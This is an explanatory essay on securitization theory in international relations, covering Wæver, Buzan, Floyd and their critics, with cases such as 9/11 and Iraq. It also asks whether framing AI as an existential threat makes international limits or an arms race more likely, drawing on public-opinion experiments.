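# Securitization theory and the framing of AI as an existential threat

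## What is securitization?

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures, such as war, secrecy or the suspension of rights. The Danish scholar Ole Wæver coined the term at the end of the 1980s in international relations, the academic study of politics between states. (Its meaning in finance, bundling loans and selling them to investors, is unrelated.) Over the next decade, Wæver, the British scholar Barry Buzan and their colleagues at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute developed the idea into a theory, and other academics came to call the group the Copenhagen School. The theory caught on far more in Europe than in the United States. Researchers now use it to study subjects as different as migration, epidemics and climate change.

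### The quarrel over the word "security"

During the Cold War, security researchers mostly studied nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union. Buzan and Hansen, in *The Evolution of International Security Studies* (2009), trace the pressure to broaden the field to the 1970s, when the nuclear relationship between the superpowers had matured. Economic and environmental security came first, followed in the 1990s by food security, the security of national identities, and "human security", which concerns the safety of people rather than states.

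Traditionalists wanted to limit security studies to states and armed force. The American scholar Stephen Walt defined the field as "the study of the threat, use, and control of military force". Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka quote this definition in *‘Securitization’ revisited* (2016) as an example of the older view. Opponents of the traditionalists, who became known as wideners, answered that an approach built around the superpowers had little to offer on civil wars, the AIDS epidemic or environmental decline.

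The definition of security matters outside academia because the word attracts money and attention. James Baker, the American secretary of state under the first President Bush, described environmental problems as threats to the security of citizens. Military and strategic institutes, which lacked an enemy after 1989, also became interested in drugs, migration and the environment. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, a 1995 chapter that grew out of a 1989 working paper, Wæver suspected that the institutes were looking for new problems to stay relevant and keep their analysts employed.

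Wæver had two objections to the wideners. One was that their list had no natural end. The peace researchers Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg, for instance, had based security on four human needs: survival, development, freedom and identity. Almost anything can harm a person in one of those respects, so almost anything becomes a security problem and the word means little. The other was that the wideners assumed more security was better. Historically, the word has centred on defence, an enemy and the state, so calling pollution a security problem invites a response of that kind, whether or not it suits pollution.

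Wæver did agree with the wideners that a threat need not be military. Buzan had suggested that military threats used to take priority because they arrive quickly and leave a defeated state at the mercy of its conqueror. Wæver reasoned that economic or political pressure belonged in the same class if it could overturn a state's political order just as thoroughly. He identified security issues by their form, meaning that someone had presented them as so urgent that no other question would matter unless the state dealt with them first. Scholars could then ask who presents problems this way, when they succeed, and what happens next, instead of asking which problems really are security problems.

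### Security as a speech act

Wæver based the mechanism of securitization on the work of the philosopher J. L. Austin, who gave the lectures *How to Do Things with Words* in 1955. Austin had noticed that some sentences perform an action rather than describe something. When a woman says "I do" at her wedding, saying the words at the right moment and in front of the right official helps bring about the marriage. Her words are neither true nor false, but they can fail, as they would if she said them at a bus stop. Philosophers call this kind of utterance a speech act.

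Austin separated three things in an utterance: the words, the act the speaker performs in saying them, and the effects on those who hear. At a wedding, these are the "I do", the marrying, and perhaps the tears of the bride's father. Wæver treated saying "security" as an act of the second kind. A head of government who calls an issue a security matter moves it into a special category and claims a right to use whatever means are necessary to stop it. The act is complete before anyone feels frightened or reassured. In their textbook chapter *Securitization Theory*, Baele and Thomson quote the 1989 paper's description of this act as "a threat but also a kind of promise". By putting an issue in that category, the state tells everyone that it will fight the threat with all it has.

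A securitizing argument is identified by its pattern, whether or not it uses the word "security". E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, an introduction for students, divides this pattern into a grave threat, a point of no return and a way out. Its example is French president François Hollande's response to the Islamic State attacks on Paris in November 2015. Hollande declared that France was at war, said that the group threatened the whole world and had to be destroyed, and announced border controls and a state of emergency. Each part of the argument supports the next. Without the point of no return, a listener might accept the threat but still prefer to wait for the police and the courts.

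Declaring that a state's survival is at stake is risky for its government. Wæver compares it to raising a bet, because a government that does so and then cannot stop the danger has revealed its own weakness. Small states therefore often avoid such language. During the Cold War, Finland was careful not to describe awkward Soviet behaviour as an infringement of its sovereignty, since it could have done nothing about it.

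### The terms of the theory

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde published the full theory in *Security* in 1998. They wanted to answer the traditionalists' complaint that broadening security studies would make the subject incoherent. They treated security as a particular type of politics that can occur in any field, and offered a method for distinguishing it from ordinary politics.

- Securitizing actor: the person or body that presents an issue as a threat to survival. Anyone may try. In practice it is usually political leaders, officials, governments, lobbyists or pressure groups.
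- Referent object: the thing that, according to the actor, is in danger and has a right to survive. Most often this is a state or a nation.
- Existential threat: a danger to the survival of the referent object. What survival means depends on the object. A state that loses its sovereignty no longer exists as a state, even if every citizen is alive and well, and a nation may fear for its identity while nobody threatens its territory.
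- Audience: those whose acceptance the actor needs, such as a public, a legislature or other governments.
- Extraordinary measures: actions outside the normal rules of politics. The 1998 book mostly calls them emergency measures.

The book examines the process in five sectors: military, political, economic, societal (collective identities such as nations and religions) and environmental. The referent object changes with the sector. Examples in Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the book, include a form of government, a single industry, the planet's climate and a local species.

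Securitization theory places any public issue on a three-position scale. An issue is non-politicized when the state does not deal with it and nobody debates it in public. It is politicized when it is part of public policy, and governments make decisions about it, spend money on it and answer to critics for both. It is securitized when people accept it as an existential threat and therefore tolerate breaking rules that would otherwise apply. Issues can move in both directions along the scale. Moving an issue from emergency treatment back to ordinary political bargaining is called desecuritization, which Wæver generally preferred to securitization.

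The scale does not measure an issue's importance. Governments spend heavily on pensions and schools, and these issues can decide elections, yet both normally stay in the middle position because the arguments about them follow the usual procedures. An issue can also be securitized while most citizens hardly think about it, as long as the audience whose consent matters has agreed.

An attempt to securitize an issue is called a securitizing move, and it succeeds only if the audience consents. The audience hardly figures in Wæver's 1995 chapter, where something is a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so". In the 1998 book, however, as quoted by Balzacq and colleagues, an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". Scholars have disagreed since then about how much acceptance is enough and whose acceptance counts.

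Wæver's own example of failed securitization is the end of communist rule in Central and Eastern Europe. For decades the regimes there could declare almost any unwelcome change a threat to the survival of the system and suppress it, if necessary with the help of Soviet tanks. In 1989 this stopped working. On Wæver's account, the collapse began among the rulers, who had lost confidence in their own story after years of economic failure. When the crisis came, none of them wanted to be the one to call for order. This explanation is hard to test, since a regime that has run out of money and foreign support may also stop declaring threats. The example does show why the theorists treat failure as a normal possibility, even for speakers who command an army and a police force.

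### An example: the response to 11 September 2001

Terrorism was already a political issue in the United States before 2001. After a bomb killed six people at the World Trade Center in 1993, prosecutors tried the bombers in an ordinary federal court in New York. Terrorism was in the middle of the scale described above because it was a serious and expensive problem but was still subject to the usual law.

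On 11 September 2001, members of al-Qaeda, an Islamist militant network, hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. The main securitizing actor was President George W. Bush. He addressed the country that evening and spoke to both houses of Congress on 20 September, describing the attacks as an act of war and announcing a "war on terror" that would continue until every terrorist group of global reach had been defeated. Bush could have called the attacks a crime, which is how prosecutors had treated the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. The choice of "war" mattered because enemy fighters can be shot on sight, without the trial that a criminal has a right to.

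The first referent object was the United States and its people. Bush also spoke of freedom and civilization as under attack, which made the threat everyone's business and gave other governments a reason to join in. (Buzan and Wæver later named securitization on this larger scale macrosecuritization.)

The securitizing move had several audiences. Congress authorized the use of military force three days after the attacks, with one vote against in the House of Representatives and none in the Senate. In October it passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers. The United States' NATO allies treated the attacks as an attack on them all, and most of the American public supported the president. Few securitizing moves have met so little resistance, so the case is a good illustration of securitization but not a typical one.

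The E-IR chapter lists the detention camp at Guantanamo Bay, torture, greater surveillance of citizens, secret drone strikes and "extraordinary rendition", the practice of seizing suspects and moving them between countries outside any legal process, as examples of the government setting rules aside. It argues that these measures would probably not have existed without the framing of a war in which suspending normal politics was permissible. This claim is counterfactual, and some harsh response was likely under any framing. The claim is more plausible for the camp and the renditions, whose legal defence rested on the argument that the country was at war, than for surveillance, which the agencies had their own reasons to want.

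The list also shows how much control an audience gives up. Congress voted for the use of force but not for torture, which most of its members did not know about at the time. Balzacq and colleagues point out that once an audience has accepted that survival is at stake, those in charge can use whatever means they deem most appropriate. The line between normal and extraordinary measures is also not always clear. Congress passed the Patriot Act by an ordinary vote, so a strict reader of the theory could question whether it belongs on the list.

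### What the theory does not claim

A threat can be real and still be constructed. The attacks of 2001 happened, and al-Qaeda intended more of them. Similarly, E-IR notes that scholars who describe the securitization of the Islamic State group do not dispute that the group exists or that it organized attacks in Europe. They claim only that the facts of an attack do not by themselves determine whether a country will treat it as a crime, a war or a failure of airport security, so someone has to persuade others to treat it as one of these.

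Securitization theory addresses only whether people treat something as a matter of survival. Judging how dangerous it is requires separate evidence about the thing itself, from engineers, doctors or intelligence officers. Wæver's remark about elites declaring something to be a security problem makes more sense if "security problem" describes how people treat the thing rather than how dangerous it is. Similarly, a court's verdict makes someone a convict without settling whether the person committed the crime.

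The two answers often differ. Critical Legal Thinking contrasts terrorism with traffic accidents, which kill many more people each year and which most societies accept as a fact of life. In 2001, some 42,000 people died on American roads, about fourteen times as many as in the September 11 attacks, and nobody suspended civil liberties in response. The comparison shows that the number of deaths does not decide which dangers a society will treat as threats to its survival. It proves less than its users sometimes suggest, because drivers are not trying to kill as many people as they can, and road deaths do not suddenly multiply by a hundred.

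A real and grave danger may therefore never be securitized, so silence about a danger is not evidence that it is small. Sometimes nobody with authority speaks up, or those who do cannot persuade anyone. Sometimes a government keeps quiet because it has no remedy to offer, as Finland did. Sometimes the people in danger cannot speak safely. Buzan and Hansen give the example of women in some societies who have been raped and who would put themselves at further risk by saying so.

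Successful securitization is also little evidence that the measures will work. An audience may accept a true warning and then support a response that makes matters worse. The "security dilemma", an older idea in international relations, describes one way this happens. A state arms itself for defence. Its neighbours cannot be sure that its aims are only defensive, so they arm too, and everyone ends up less safe.

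### The question about AI

Some of the scientists and company heads who develop artificial intelligence warn that it could cause human extinction. In securitization theory, this is a securitizing move with humanity as the referent object, whether or not the warning is correct. If governments accepted the warning, they might take measures they would not otherwise consider, but the warning alone does not determine which. They might agree to legally binding international limits on developing or using AI. Or they might decide that the real danger is a rival state with better AI, hand the matter to their armed forces and intelligence services, and try to develop it first. Does presenting AI as a threat to survival make limits or a race more likely?

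## When does calling something a security threat work?

In their 1998 book, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde argue that a securitizing move is more likely to succeed if the argument has the right form, the speaker has standing with the audience, and the threat resembles things that people already fear. They model these three "facilitating conditions" on Austin's conditions for speech acts, but theirs are less strict. A speaker without authority may still convince a country that it is in danger, but is less likely to.

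The British government's case for invading Iraq in 2003 met all three conditions reasonably well, but much of the British public still rejected it.

### Three conditions for success

To have the right form, a security argument must present a threat, a point of no return and a way out. In September 2002 Tony Blair's government published a dossier claiming that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and could use some of them within 45 minutes of an order. Blair also argued that terrorists might one day obtain such weapons, and that by then it would be too late to act. The way out was to disarm Iraq, by force if its ruler, Saddam Hussein, would not cooperate. A listener can reject any of the three parts of such an argument. France and Germany asked for more time for the United Nations weapons inspectors. They could do so without calling Iraq harmless, because they were only denying that the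 point of no return was near.

A speaker's standing depends on their relationship with a particular audience. *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel, 2007) quotes the 1998 book's remark that some people are "generally accepted voices of security". A prime minister is usually one of them, partly because prime ministers see intelligence that their listeners do not. Speakers can also have standing without holding government office. A well-known epidemiologist may have more standing on a new virus than the minister of health. The same speaker can have standing with one audience and none with another, as Blair discovered with his own party.

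The third condition concerns the threat itself. It is easier to raise the alarm about something people generally consider dangerous, such as tanks, hostile crowds or polluted water. Saddam Hussein's forces had killed thousands of Kurds with poison gas at Halabja in 1988, so few people needed persuading that he was capable of using chemical weapons. In a master's thesis, Do draws on social psychologists' research into how groups treat outsiders, and suspects that it is easier to raise the alarm about threats posed by people. If so, people would approve emergency measures against biological weapons more readily than against bacterial infections.

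Stritzel finds this third condition awkward because it seems to let physical facts cause a securitizing move to succeed, when the theory is supposed to explain how people turn facts into threats by talking about them. Wæver later reworded the condition to cover whatever people have historically associated with danger. On that reading, tanks help a speaker because the audience remembers what tanks have done. Audiences have no such memories of a new danger, so those who warn of one often borrow a precedent from elsewhere.

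President Bush made much the same claim about Iraq to Americans and, according to *‘Securitization’ revisited*, persuaded a majority of them. The form of the claim, the speaker's rank and the alleged weapons hardly differed between Britain and the United States, but only the United States had suffered the attacks of September 2001. Much of the criticism of the three conditions concerns such differences, which are not part of the speaker's argument and are often beyond the speaker's control.

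### Which audience has to agree?

The 1998 book makes securitization depend on an audience but gives little help in identifying it. Stritzel asks how a researcher should choose between several possible audiences, and when an audience counts as persuaded. He also doubts whether the model suits a dictatorship, where people may keep quiet out of fear. The Belgian scholar Thierry Balzacq had already raised the problem in *The Three Faces of Securitization* (2005). He saw securitization as a form of persuasion in which speakers have to fit their case to what listeners already believe and feel, so that listeners help shape the claim as well as approve or reject it. Wæver conceded that the term "audience" needed "a better definition and probably differentiation".

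Mark Salter distinguished four settings in which a speaker may have to argue that something is a security threat: before the general public, the political elite, technical officials and scientists. Each group expects a different kind of argument. A story about a single victim may persuade a television audience but not a committee of engineers. *‘Securitization’ revisited* finds this distinction useful but incomplete, because Salter does not connect the settings, which makes it hard to follow a policy from one to the next.

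Sarah Léonard and Christian Kaunert drew on the work of the American political scientist John Kingdon, who studied how proposals become law. In Kingdon's model, recognition of a problem, ideas for solving it and the political mood develop separately, and policy changes when someone brings them together. In security policy, a speaker may therefore have to convince experts that a measure is workable and politicians that it is worth voting for, and can succeed with one group but fail with the other. Wertman and Kaunert (2022), writing seventeen years after Balzacq's article, still put the audience first among the parts of the theory that need development.

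The most useful refinement in practice is the "enabling audience", the one whose agreement gives the speaker, or another authority, the power to act. In his study of Britain and Iraq, Paul Roe separates moral support, which a public can give or withhold, from formal support, such as a vote in a legislature. Blair failed to get moral support from the public, but he got formal support from Parliament, which was enough to go to war.

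Dictatorships are a harder case, though they perhaps don't refute the theory. Juha Vuori, who applied it to non-democratic states, concluded that rulers there also use security claims to protect their legitimacy. That would be pointless if nobody's opinion mattered to them, so an audience exists even if it consists of party officials and generals. The difficulty is greater for threats to the whole world, because no legislature votes on behalf of humanity. Buzan and Wæver acknowledged in their work on macrosecuritization that the relevant audiences are very hard to identify.

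### Do circumstances matter more than words?

Stritzel believes that the Copenhagen School moves between two theories. In the one he calls internalist, successfully declaring a threat itself changes the situation and may give the speaker authority. In the externalist theory, a declaration succeeds because of existing circumstances, such as the speaker's position and what the audience already believes. Stritzel points to a single page of the 1998 book that describes securitization both as a process of building a shared understanding and as an utterance that is itself the act.

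He prefers the externalist theory and proposes that researchers examine three layers: the text of the claim, the existing discourse it fits into, and the power that the speaker's position confers. His example is organised crime in the United States, which politicians came to treat as a national threat between the early 1950s and the late 1960s. By then, newspapers and Hollywood had for decades portrayed gangsters with Italian accents, sharp suits and Thompson submachine guns, and had spread the idea of a criminal corporation with a charismatic boss, modelled on Al Capone. Officials who warned of a nationwide conspiracy were therefore describing something their listeners had already seen in films.

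The Federal Bureau of Narcotics, which was much less famous than the FBI, pressed the case hardest of any official body. It worked largely in the background, by controlling information that others needed. A researcher who studied only famous speeches would probably have missed it.

McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, argues that securitization theory is too narrow in three ways. First, it focuses on the speech of powerful people and neglects images, although television footage of the World Trade Center collapsing did much to shape Americans' sense of danger. Second, it focuses on the moment when someone speaks and neglects how an issue can gradually come to be seen as a threat over years. Third, it treats security as always being about threats, when people may also understand it as protecting things they value. In the immigration debate, for instance, some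 have focused on the needs of the immigrants themselves.

Pictures are hard to add to the theory because the Copenhagen School thinks of a securitizing actor as someone who wants particular measures and argues for them. A camera crew filming a burning building usually wants no measures, and two viewers may draw opposite lessons from the film.

The Copenhagen School makes two replies on context. First, its list of conditions already includes the speaker's standing and the features of the threat, so it never claimed that words alone were enough. Second, Wæver warned that putting too much weight on conditions would make the outcome look inevitable and leave no room for political choice. The history of organised crime gives him some support. In 1950 Estes Kefauver was a first-term senator from Tennessee, little known nationally. He gained much of his standing by warning about the Mafia in televised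 hearings that he chaired, which made him a national figure, and he ran for president in 1952.

Few scholars would now leave context out, but *‘Securitization’ revisited* argues that most of them sort contexts into types without showing which features change the result. Until someone shows this, it is too easy to explain a failed warning by saying afterwards that the circumstances were unfavourable.

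### Security without speeches

Other critics argue that speeches matter less than everyday office work. The French scholar Didier Bigo studies police officers, border guards and intelligence officers, whom he calls professionals of insecurity. Other academics call this approach the Paris School. Its members borrow from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu the idea of a field, a social space in which people compete for influence but share interests, methods and a belief that they understand the subject better than outsiders do. Bigo argues that the professionals have placed migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking on a single "security continuum" and apply the same tools to all of them, which leaves less room for other ways of looking at a problem such as asylum.

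Balzacq found an example in the European Union's databases on crime, borders and migration. As officials made the systems compatible with one another, more staff began to work as security professionals, including some who had not previously seen themselves that way. This did not require a minister to announce that asylum seekers threatened Europe's survival. Tugba Basaran made a similar observation about airport waiting zones, where states hold foreigners who have not been formally admitted. Governments created these seemingly exceptional places through ordinary laws.

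The 1998 book answers that a society may build its response to a lasting threat into permanent institutions, after which nobody needs to repeat the argument. The Dutch, for example, repair their dikes without debating each time whether flooding is dangerous. On this view, officials' routines are left over from earlier securitizing moves. The Paris School replies that the order is often reversed. Jef Huysmans argues that new databases and computer networks frequently come first and influence how politicians later describe the problem.

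Both sequences surely occur. But a drawback of the Paris School's approach is that if an entry in a database is enough to make something a security matter, the category again has no clear limit, which was Wæver's original complaint about the wideners.

Lene Hansen made a different objection in *The Little Mermaid's Silent Security Dilemma* (2000). If speech is what creates security issues, then people who cannot safely speak have no security issues. Her main example is honour killings in Pakistan, in which relatives murder a woman they believe has disgraced the family. Like the rape victims whom Buzan and Hansen describe, these women may put themselves at greater risk by speaking, so a researcher looking for securitizing moves will find nothing. Hansen adds that even when the issue comes up, people tend to discuss it as a matter of religion or family, so women as a group never become the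 referent object.

Defenders of the theory can reply that the second condition predicts this result, since the women lack standing. That explains their silence but doesn't help anyone detect it. *How to do things with silence* (2018) suggests treating silence as something people do and asking what it achieves, instead of searching it for a hidden message. For example, a village that stops talking when the police arrive is protecting somebody. This approach gives researchers a reason to start with people who have little power, though they still need other evidence to learn why those people are silent.

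### How can one tell whether it worked?

These arguments leave researchers with at least three tests of success: whether the audience agreed, whether exceptional measures followed, and whether officials changed what they do. The tests lead to different conclusions about Britain and Iraq.

On 18 March 2003, the House of Commons voted by 412 to 149 to support the use of force against Iraq. The move had succeeded by that day if its audience was Parliament, but not if its audience was the public. At least 750,000 people had marched against the war in London a month earlier, and most polls found more Britons against than in favour of an invasion without new authority from the United Nations. Support rose above half once the fighting began, but people often rally behind troops already in action, so the rise is doubtful evidence that the public accepted the argument about weapons.

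The move met the test of exceptional measures two days after the vote, when the invasion started. Going to war without the explicit approval of the UN Security Council is exceptional by most standards. But a British prime minister could at that time send troops into battle without asking Parliament, so Blair allowed more domestic debate than the rules required. A researcher who defines securitization as the suspension of normal politics would have to decide whether to judge the case by the rules of the United Nations or those of Westminster.

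By the test of practice, Britain securitized Iraq earlier. It had enforced sanctions on Iraq since 1990, patrolled Iraqi skies since the early 1990s, and joined the United States in bombing the country in December 1998. British officials had therefore treated Iraq as a security threat for more than a decade before the dossier. On this evidence, Blair's speeches of 2002 and 2003 won consent for a much larger measure against a country that was already securitized.

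Some scholars combine the tests. James Sperling and Mark Webber, whose work Floyd discusses in *Collective securitisation in the EU* (2018), study how organisations such as NATO come to treat something as a common threat. Like the Copenhagen School, they see a sequence that runs from an actor and a move through an audience to policy action, so the process is unfinished if the audience agrees and then does nothing. In a 2016 article, Floyd proposed dropping the audience from the test. She counts a move as successful if the speaker, or someone under the speaker's instructions, changes their behaviour and justifies the change by citing the threat, even if the change breaks no rule.

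Floyd's test is easier to apply than the original one because researchers can observe actions more easily than beliefs. Its drawback is that a government that ignores everyone and acts alone still counts as having securitized an issue successfully. For a binding treaty, the test would miss the most difficult step, which is getting other governments to agree.

Scholars who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether an issue has been securitized, because they use different tests. Suppose most citizens of a country tell pollsters that something threatens their survival, but their government spends only a little more on research and changes no laws. The issue has been securitized if the test is whether the public accepts the threat, but not if the test is whether the government takes exceptional measures.

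The choice also affects what researchers can learn about the three conditions. *'Securitization' revisited* observes that scholars have mostly studied successes. If every successful case they studied had a prominent speaker, they still can't tell whether prominence made a difference, because the failures may have had prominent speakers too.

### What experiments have found

*An Experimental Agenda for Securitization Theory* (Baele and Thomson, 2017) proposed using experiments to find out when securitizing moves succeed or fail. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly divide respondents into groups and give each group a different text. Because the groups are otherwise alike, any sizeable difference in their answers must come from the texts. Researchers can remove the point of no return from an argument, attribute the argument to a different speaker or replace a human enemy with a virus,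 whereas a historian cannot rerun 2003 without the dossier. Baele and Thomson intended experiments to supplement case studies. Experiments are less suited to addressing the other criticisms, since a ten-minute questionnaire cannot easily simulate an intelligence agency's routines or the position of someone who dares not speak.

Climate change was an early subject of this research because campaigners hoped that national security arguments would win over people whom environmental arguments didn't reach. Teresa Myers and colleagues (2012), in *A Public Health Frame Arouses Hopeful Emotions about Climate Change*, tested this on 1,127 Americans in December 2010. The researchers had already sorted respondents into six groups by their views on climate change, from alarmed to dismissive. Each person then read a news article presenting climate change as a danger to the environment, public health or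 national security, along with the benefits of acting, and reported what they felt as they read.

The health article was the most likely to produce hope and other feelings that go with support for climate policy. The security article may have backfired, because it tended to anger people who already doubted or dismissed climate change, the people it was supposed to win over. The researchers were right to put this cautiously. They had only about sixty readers on average for each of the eighteen combinations of group and article, and they measured feelings, not willingness to accept any particular measure. In their textbook chapter, Baele and Thomson criticise securitization scholars for paying little attention to any emotion except fear. A listener who suspects manipulation may become angry, and that anger can lead them to reject a warning that would have worked on someone else.

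The largest experiments on how AI is framed concern the extinction warning. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, ran three of them with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a potential catastrophe, described its present effects on society, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their worry about immediate harms, which remained greater throughout. Hoes and Gilardi thus found no sign of the distraction from present harms that critics of the warning had feared.

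This is good evidence that even a few headlines describing the threat can have an effect, but it covers only the first part of a securitizing argument. The study measured concern, and people who are concerned about a catastrophe may want a treaty, a faster national programme or no action at all.

An older experiment comes closer to testing the choice between limits and a race. In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe (2019) surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 and told all of them that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read an article in which a national security official urged the United States to stay ahead. Others read a warning from Elon Musk that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, or a similar warning that quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. A control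 group read no article.

Only the Musk article had a clear effect, lowering agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by about a quarter. The official's appeal to keep ahead of China did not raise support, perhaps because the introduction had already mentioned the race to all respondents. Because of that introduction, the experiment also cannot show how talk of an arms race affects people who have not heard of one. Nor can it show whether Musk's argument or his name caused the drop, since the Hawking article raised the same danger and changed little. Most respondents in 2018 had never used a system like today's chatbots, so the figure may not hold now.

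Zhang and Dafoe found that support for investment was hardly related to support for cooperation, though they had expected people to see the two as competing. Many respondents favoured both. Two surveys from 2026 suggest the same.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which respondents compared packages of rules whose features varied at random. On average, they preferred safety to innovation, government to private authority, and international to national regulation. The preference for international rules was modest for AI in workplaces and policing, and stronger for military AI. People who considered AI a high risk were more supportive of regulation in general.

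*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, found that people who considered AI risky were more supportive of its military use. The researchers had predicted the opposite. One of their explanations is the security dilemma, in which someone who thinks AI is dangerous may want their own side to have it. Another is that respondents who call AI risky may only mean that it is important.

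Neither survey tested the effect of framing, because the researchers did not try to change how respondents saw AI before asking for their views. Still, the results suggest that a frightened public will not necessarily choose restraint. The same worry is associated with support for regulation in one survey and support for military AI in the other, and a person could hold both views. Governments could find some support in these answers for either a treaty or a weapons programme.

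Polls on the extinction warning need similar care. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two groups' responses to it. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the sentence, and in 2024 about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. The groups and dates differ too much for the gap to mean much. Even among the voters, agreeing meant endorsing a priority, not accepting a ban, an inspection or a cost.

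A measured change in opinion is therefore not yet a securitization. The respondents are members of the public, and the British case shows that a government can act without their support if the enabling audience agrees. Nor can the public ratify a treaty, however convinced it is. Most experiments also give people one message and ask for their views minutes later, whereas real warnings have to remain persuasive for years amid opposition, rival warnings and other news. Respondents also give up nothing by choosing an answer. A closer test would present competing framings to legislators and officials who can authorise measures, and ask them which existing rules they would set aside.

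## Should dangers be treated as matters of survival?

A government may persuade people to accept extraordinary measures and still be wrong to ask for them. Wæver thought such requests were usually wrong, and summed up his preference for desecuritization in the slogan "less security, more politics". Other scholars reply that some dangers justify emergency measures, or that many need lasting precautions rather than emergency measures or ordinary political bargaining.

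### The case for less security

Wæver calls a country insecure when it faces a threat and has no response, and secure when it faces a threat and has taken measures against it. In both cases, the threat dominates the country's politics. The country is better off when nobody thinks about the matter in terms of security, and adding more defences does not bring that about. Denmark and Sweden, for example, fought each other for centuries, but nobody now thinks of war between them as a security issue.

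Wæver's model for getting there was détente, the easing of relations between the Cold War blocs. Open Western pressure gave communist governments an excuse to suppress their citizens' contacts with the West. Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor from 1969 to 1974, therefore began by accepting the existing borders in Eastern Europe. This removed a threat the regimes could cite and made it easier to negotiate over travel, trade and human rights. The peace researcher Egbert Jahn described the task as turning threats into challenges, which governments could handle by ordinary means. Wæver claims only that détente softened the regimes enough for other changes to bring them down in 1989.

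Wæver objected to emergency talk within a democracy because it shuts most people out of the decision. Someone who says there is no time to argue is asking the legislature to stop examining what the government does. Floyd, in *Symposium introduction* (2022), quotes Wæver's view that any securitization inevitably narrows choice and empowers "a smaller elite". The same elite largely decides what counts as a threat, so he saw no reliable way to stop rulers from using the label for their own ends. According to Baele and Thomson, critics also say that securitization tends to put blame on particular groups of people and gets in the way of long-term policies.

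Emergency treatment is also hard to end. Seventeen days after the attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1373, which required every member state to make financing terrorism a crime. Nearly all reported on their progress within months. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that fear can produce binding international rules, but the obligations have no end date, and the Council has since added others, such as collecting data on airline passengers and building biometric databases. The legal scholar Fiona de Londras, writing in the same symposium, sees no way back from these arrangements. Floyd thinks dismantling them would be difficult but possible. The agencies involved depend on counterterrorism budgets, so one way would be to give them another real threat to work on, though she doubts this would be right.

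### When might it be justified?

Wæver compares emergency politics with an ordinary politics that works reasonably well. Roe (2012), in *Is securitization a 'negative' concept?*, questioned whether emergency politics must be as bad as its critics assume. He was answering Claudia Aradau, who argued that securitization always rushes decisions and turns some people into enemies. Roe traced this view to the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who thought that politics rested on distinguishing friends from enemies. People who do not share Schmitt's idea of security need not accept Aradau's conclusion.

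Roe later illustrated the point with the example of a wave of burglaries by disaffected young people. The police can arrest the burglars, householders can install alarms, and the town can open youth centres that teach skills and help people find work. All of these make homes safer, but only the arrests treat anyone as an enemy. Wæver could fairly reply that a youth centre is ordinary social policy. In that case, he and Roe disagree mainly about how to use the word "security". Floyd also thinks measures of this kind belong with desecuritization.

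Floyd accepts that securitization does harm and asks when the harm is justified. Her book *The Morality of Security* (2019) adapts the just war tradition, a centuries-old body of thought about when and how people may fight wars. She sets five conditions for starting a just securitization:

- Just reason: an existential threat really exists, with a sufficiently high probability of doing the damage, whether or not anyone has noticed it.
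- Just referent object: the thing under threat deserves protection. Human beings always do. A state does only if it meets a minimum of its people's basic needs and respects those of outsiders, and an ecosystem or a species only if enough people's needs depend on it.
- Right intention: the securitizing actor sincerely means to protect what they say they are protecting.
- Proportionality: the expected good is greater than the expected harm.
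- Chance of success: securitization is more likely to remove the threat than less harmful alternatives are.

Other conditions govern how a government carries out and ends securitization. The measures must address only the threat that justified them, be effective while doing as little harm as possible, and respect certain human rights. Once the threat has passed, the government must end the measures, preferably in public, and take steps to prevent a relapse. If the securitization was unjust from the start, the government must end it at once.

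Floyd's first condition, that the threat be real, is the largest departure from the Copenhagen School, which studies how people come to accept a threat and leaves others to judge whether it is real. Floyd reasons that only a real threat can excuse breaking important rules. The British case for invading Iraq fails this condition because Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. But in 2002 the existence of those stockpiles was in dispute, so the condition is much easier for a historian to apply than for a minister. It is hardest to apply to a new danger whose probability nobody can calculate.

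The criminologist Ian Loader, another contributor to the symposium, doubts that leaders in a crisis would stop to work through such a list. They might also deny that they were securitizing anything. Floyd replies that there was time to think during the coronavirus pandemic, since in Britain a fortnight passed between Boris Johnson first telling people with symptoms to stay at home and the lockdown becoming law. But the example also counts against this reply, because many critics of Johnson's government blame that delay for thousands of deaths. Loader also suggests asking what democratic politics would need to deal with serious dangers without declaring emergencies, a question Floyd's conditions do not address.

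Floyd admitted in her 2019 book that her standards are so high that possibly no actual securitization has met them. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* (2024), she nevertheless argues that securitization becomes a duty once less harmful measures have failed. In her view, a government needs to have tried those measures only once, provided that they demonstrably failed. Before then, it may securitize if that offers the best prospects, but it doesn't have to.

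Wæver expects a government to justify declaring an emergency, while Floyd can also expect it to justify continuing to negotiate after negotiation has failed. But failure is hard to recognize, since diplomats can describe thirty years of disappointing climate talks as slow progress. And if a danger could strike only once and leave no chance of recovery, the disaster itself might be the proof that milder measures had failed.

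### Whose normal politics?

Wæver's preference for desecuritization, or returning issues to ordinary politics, assumes that ordinary politics is tolerable. Howell and Richter-Montpetit (2019), in *Is securitization theory racist?*, argue that this assumption has racist foundations. They say the Copenhagen School portrays normal politics as civilized dialogue, places its highest form in Europe, and leaves out the colonial and racial violence that accompanied it. They say the theory also presents Africa as the opposite, a place of primal anarchy where people see threats everywhere.

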